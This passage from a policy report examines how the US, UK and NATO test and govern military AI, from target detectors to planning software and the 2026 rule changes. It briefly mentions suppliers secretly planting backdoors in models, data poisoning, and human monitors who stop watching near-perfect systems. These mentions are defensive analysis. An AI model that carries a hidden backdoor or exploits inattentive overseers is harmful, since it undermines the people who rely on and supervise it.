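The directive doesn't cover software that isn't part of a weapon system, which seems to leave out planning software such as the Maven Smart System, even when it recommends targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. Rules written that way could require tests of the target database, where the mistake at Minab began, as well as the missile.

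### The June 2026 memorandum

President Trump ordered changes to the directive in a June 2026 memorandum, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). The Pentagon had 90 days, until early September, to update it and must review it every year. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. Some of the 2023 provisions may have changed since then.

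The memorandum also gave the Pentagon, acting through the NSA's director, and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. The memorandum defines reliability as performing without failure "under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended ones. Three hundred desert trials without a failure are evidence that a detector is reliable there, but testers have to try it in other conditions, such as snow, to find out whether it is robust.

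The memorandum calls for securing everything from chips to data pipelines and labelling systems. It also calls on agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on. A contract can stop an honest supplier from switching a model off, but it offers little protection against a supplier who has secretly planted a backdoor.

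### Britain, NATO and the lawyers

Britain's rules are in JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's policy *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). They apply to all defence projects that include AI, so they cover planning software as well as weapons. According to *Implementing Dependable AI in Defence*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, systems must perform reliably within their operational design domain and users must monitor them continuously. Suppliers must also give assurance about where their data came from.

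The UK Ministry of Defence's policy is more explicit about data than the American directive, but also partly aspirational. The ministry calls it an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Under the policy, a team that can't yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply. This makes it hard to tell from the policy alone which requirements a particular British system has met. The ministry promised to review the policy at least every two years, which made a review due by November 2026.

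NATO members adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. Their reliability principle closely resembles the Pentagon's, under which systems should have well-defined uses and be tested within those uses throughout their lives. NATO's data and AI review board began work on a certification standard in 2023. An army that receives a detector from an ally needs a standard of this kind because it can't learn from a shared principle how many trials the ally ran, or where.

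In 2024, NGA announced a pilot accreditation programme for models that analyse satellite images. Accreditation would be most useful if each certificate named the regions, seasons and sensors for which NGA had tested the model. A general certificate could lead users to trust a model in places where it had never worked.

New weapons also need legal review. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined it, including Britain, to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined, but its Department of Defense requires legal reviews when it acquires or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

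A lawyer can't judge from a file of parameters whether a weapon will distinguish soldiers from civilians, and has to rely on test results. If the tests left out villages like those where the army will fight, the legal review won't cover them either. Retraining can also change the weapon's behaviour after the legal review. The American directive doesn't specify whether new training data alone count as a modification that needs another review. Retraining probably should require one if it changes which objects the weapon attacks.

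### Fewer testers and earlier deadlines

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's operational test office to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff, and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant functions there. Under Directive 3000.09, this office approves the operational test plans for major weapon programmes, oversees standards for realistic testing and decides what data to collect once a weapon is in use. The armed services do most of the testing, so the cuts didn't end it, but they weakened the main check by people who don't answer to the service that wants the weapon.

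The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found other problems in October 2026. According to Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, officials said that the Pentagon's AI projects don't always follow its own guidelines closely. The projects GAO surveyed included systems for target recognition and for seeing through camouflage. A project can break a guideline and still work well, so this is evidence about oversight more than performance.

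Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) reports that GAO found the AI oversight office 70% understaffed and nearly half of the plan for responsible AI unfinished. Bureaucracy Times is a little-known website, so these figures deserve some caution.

Meanwhile, deadlines are getting shorter. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one new headquarters, which is to start work by 1 October 2027. Its mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. None of the milestones the article lists concerns testing, though a one-page memo about setting up a headquarters may not be the place for it. Also in November 2026, Hegseth issued guidance to shorten the Pentagon's approval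 process for weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

Congress may add its own rules. A Senate panel approved some in the summer, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

### Speed against assurance

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the June memorandum as a decisive shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. The White House argues that earlier administrations slowed adoption with undue bureaucracy while competitors kept deploying their systems. The UK Government's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026) makes a similar case and says that AI models' capabilities now double every four months.

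A better argument for speed comes from the way these systems fail. A detector goes out of date when the enemy repaints its trucks. If approving a retrained version takes six months, soldiers spend those months using a detector known to be out of date. Use in the field also produces the most representative data an army can get, as Ukraine's collection of combat footage shows. Delay carries risk too, because soldiers using older methods in the meantime also hit the wrong targets.

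But a hurried army is more likely to overlook a mistake, as may have happened at Minab. An army can also withdraw a faulty detector much more easily before thousands of drones and their crews depend on it.

These arguments mostly apply to different decisions. For a routine update, an army can have both speed and assurance if it has already built secret test sets for each region and season. It can then run a retrained detector on all of them in a day and check whether the detector has improved on striped trucks but got worse on buses. A new weapon, or an old one in a new place, needs field trials and a red team, and haste is much riskier in these cases. Building test sets and keeping them current takes skilled people, so an army that wants frequent updates would lose more than it saves by cutting its test staff.

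The June memorandum covers some of this by calling for a plan for computing facilities that should include an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

### Rules for the data themselves

Most of these rules concern the finished system. In *Bytes and Battles* (2024), Yasmin Afina and Sarah Grand-Clément, then at the UN's disarmament research institute, argued that discussions of responsible military AI should include data governance, meaning rules for how armed forces collect, check, share and use data. They cite the shortage of relevant military data, harmful biases and data poisoning. They also look for lessons in civilian practice, while recognising that not all of it will transfer.

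The civilian practice of documenting machine learning systems in "cards" is already spreading to defence. Burges Salmon reports that British guidance for defence suppliers asks for data cards and system cards in addition to model cards, which describe only the model. A data card is a short description of a dataset. If the card records that a detector's training images came from two regions between May and September, a buyer can tell before using the detector that it may fail in snow.

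A card stating that a dataset has no images of tanks under netting would also be useful to an enemy, so armies will want to classify it, and allies and contractors may then be unable to see it. Compliance with international rules would also be hard to check, because no state will let others inspect its targeting data. States could still agree on procedures, such as keeping records of provenance and holding back independent test data, without revealing the data. Outsiders couldn't verify that armies followed these procedures, but armies have good reasons to follow them anyway.

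### Reliability or fit?

In *From Reliability to Fit* (2026), C. Anthony Pfaff of the US Army War College argues that reliability is the wrong thing to measure for military AI that proposes plans or predicts what an enemy intends. He accepts it as the standard for a model that identifies enemy vehicles, where operators can in principle check whether a vehicle was a tank and retrain the model if it was wrong.

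Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which don't. The location of the enemy's tanks is a puzzle, but what the enemy commander will do next week is a mystery, partly because the commander may not have decided. Counting successes doesn't show whether the software is any good, because a plan can fail and still have been the best one available, or succeed for reasons unrelated to the software's reasoning.

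He also argues that reliability can create danger. People stop paying attention to a machine that is nearly always right, so they miss its rare mistakes, and their own skills fade. This is a serious problem for any safeguard that depends on a human monitor.

Pfaff proposes judging whether the whole system of people, software and procedures fits its surroundings. Representational fit means the system picks out relevant information and presents it accurately and intelligibly. Inferential fit means it produces plausible explanations that suit the situation and don't rest on spurious correlations. Adaptive fit means these explanations lead to timely decisions, and people and software revise their picture when events contradict it. Commanders would reassess all three in each round of decisions and watch for signs that the system's understanding was drifting from reality.

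*Trust in AI*, a paper from the British think tank RUSI, argues that trust doesn't depend only on a technology's performance and reliability, and that fixing data integrity problems can't guarantee trust.

Pfaff is right that testing the model alone is not enough. An accurate detector is useless if nobody reads its alarms, so testers should include the operators. But fit is much harder to test than reliability. His commentary gives no scale or pass mark for it, so two staffs could disagree about the same system, and a programme under pressure to meet a deadline could declare that its system fits.

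Predictions are also easier to check than he suggests. Nobody can prove that a single forecast of a 70% chance of attack was right or wrong, but if a system makes 200 such forecasts, about 140 attacks should follow. If only 80 follow, the system is overconfident. Weather services have judged their forecasts this way for decades. The method works less well when commanders change the outcome by acting on a forecast. A war also may not provide 200 similar cases, though large exercises could provide some.

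The feedback that Pfaff relies on can also mislead. Commanders adapt to what they see, and an enemy can control part of what they see by using inflatable tanks and false radio calls. After a strike on a dummy launcher, reports may record a real launcher as destroyed, and the staff will conclude that its picture of the enemy is accurate.

Pfaff compares this kind of trust to that of a predator, which doesn't have to catch all the prey it chases, "just enough to survive". The comparison works for missed opportunities, but not for a missile that hits a school. Whether a building is a school is a puzzle with a right answer, and planning software starts from thousands of such answers from detectors, maps and databases. Fit may be a sensible extra standard for the plans, but the software will still plan badly if those answers are wrong, and ordinary reliability tests can find many of the errors.
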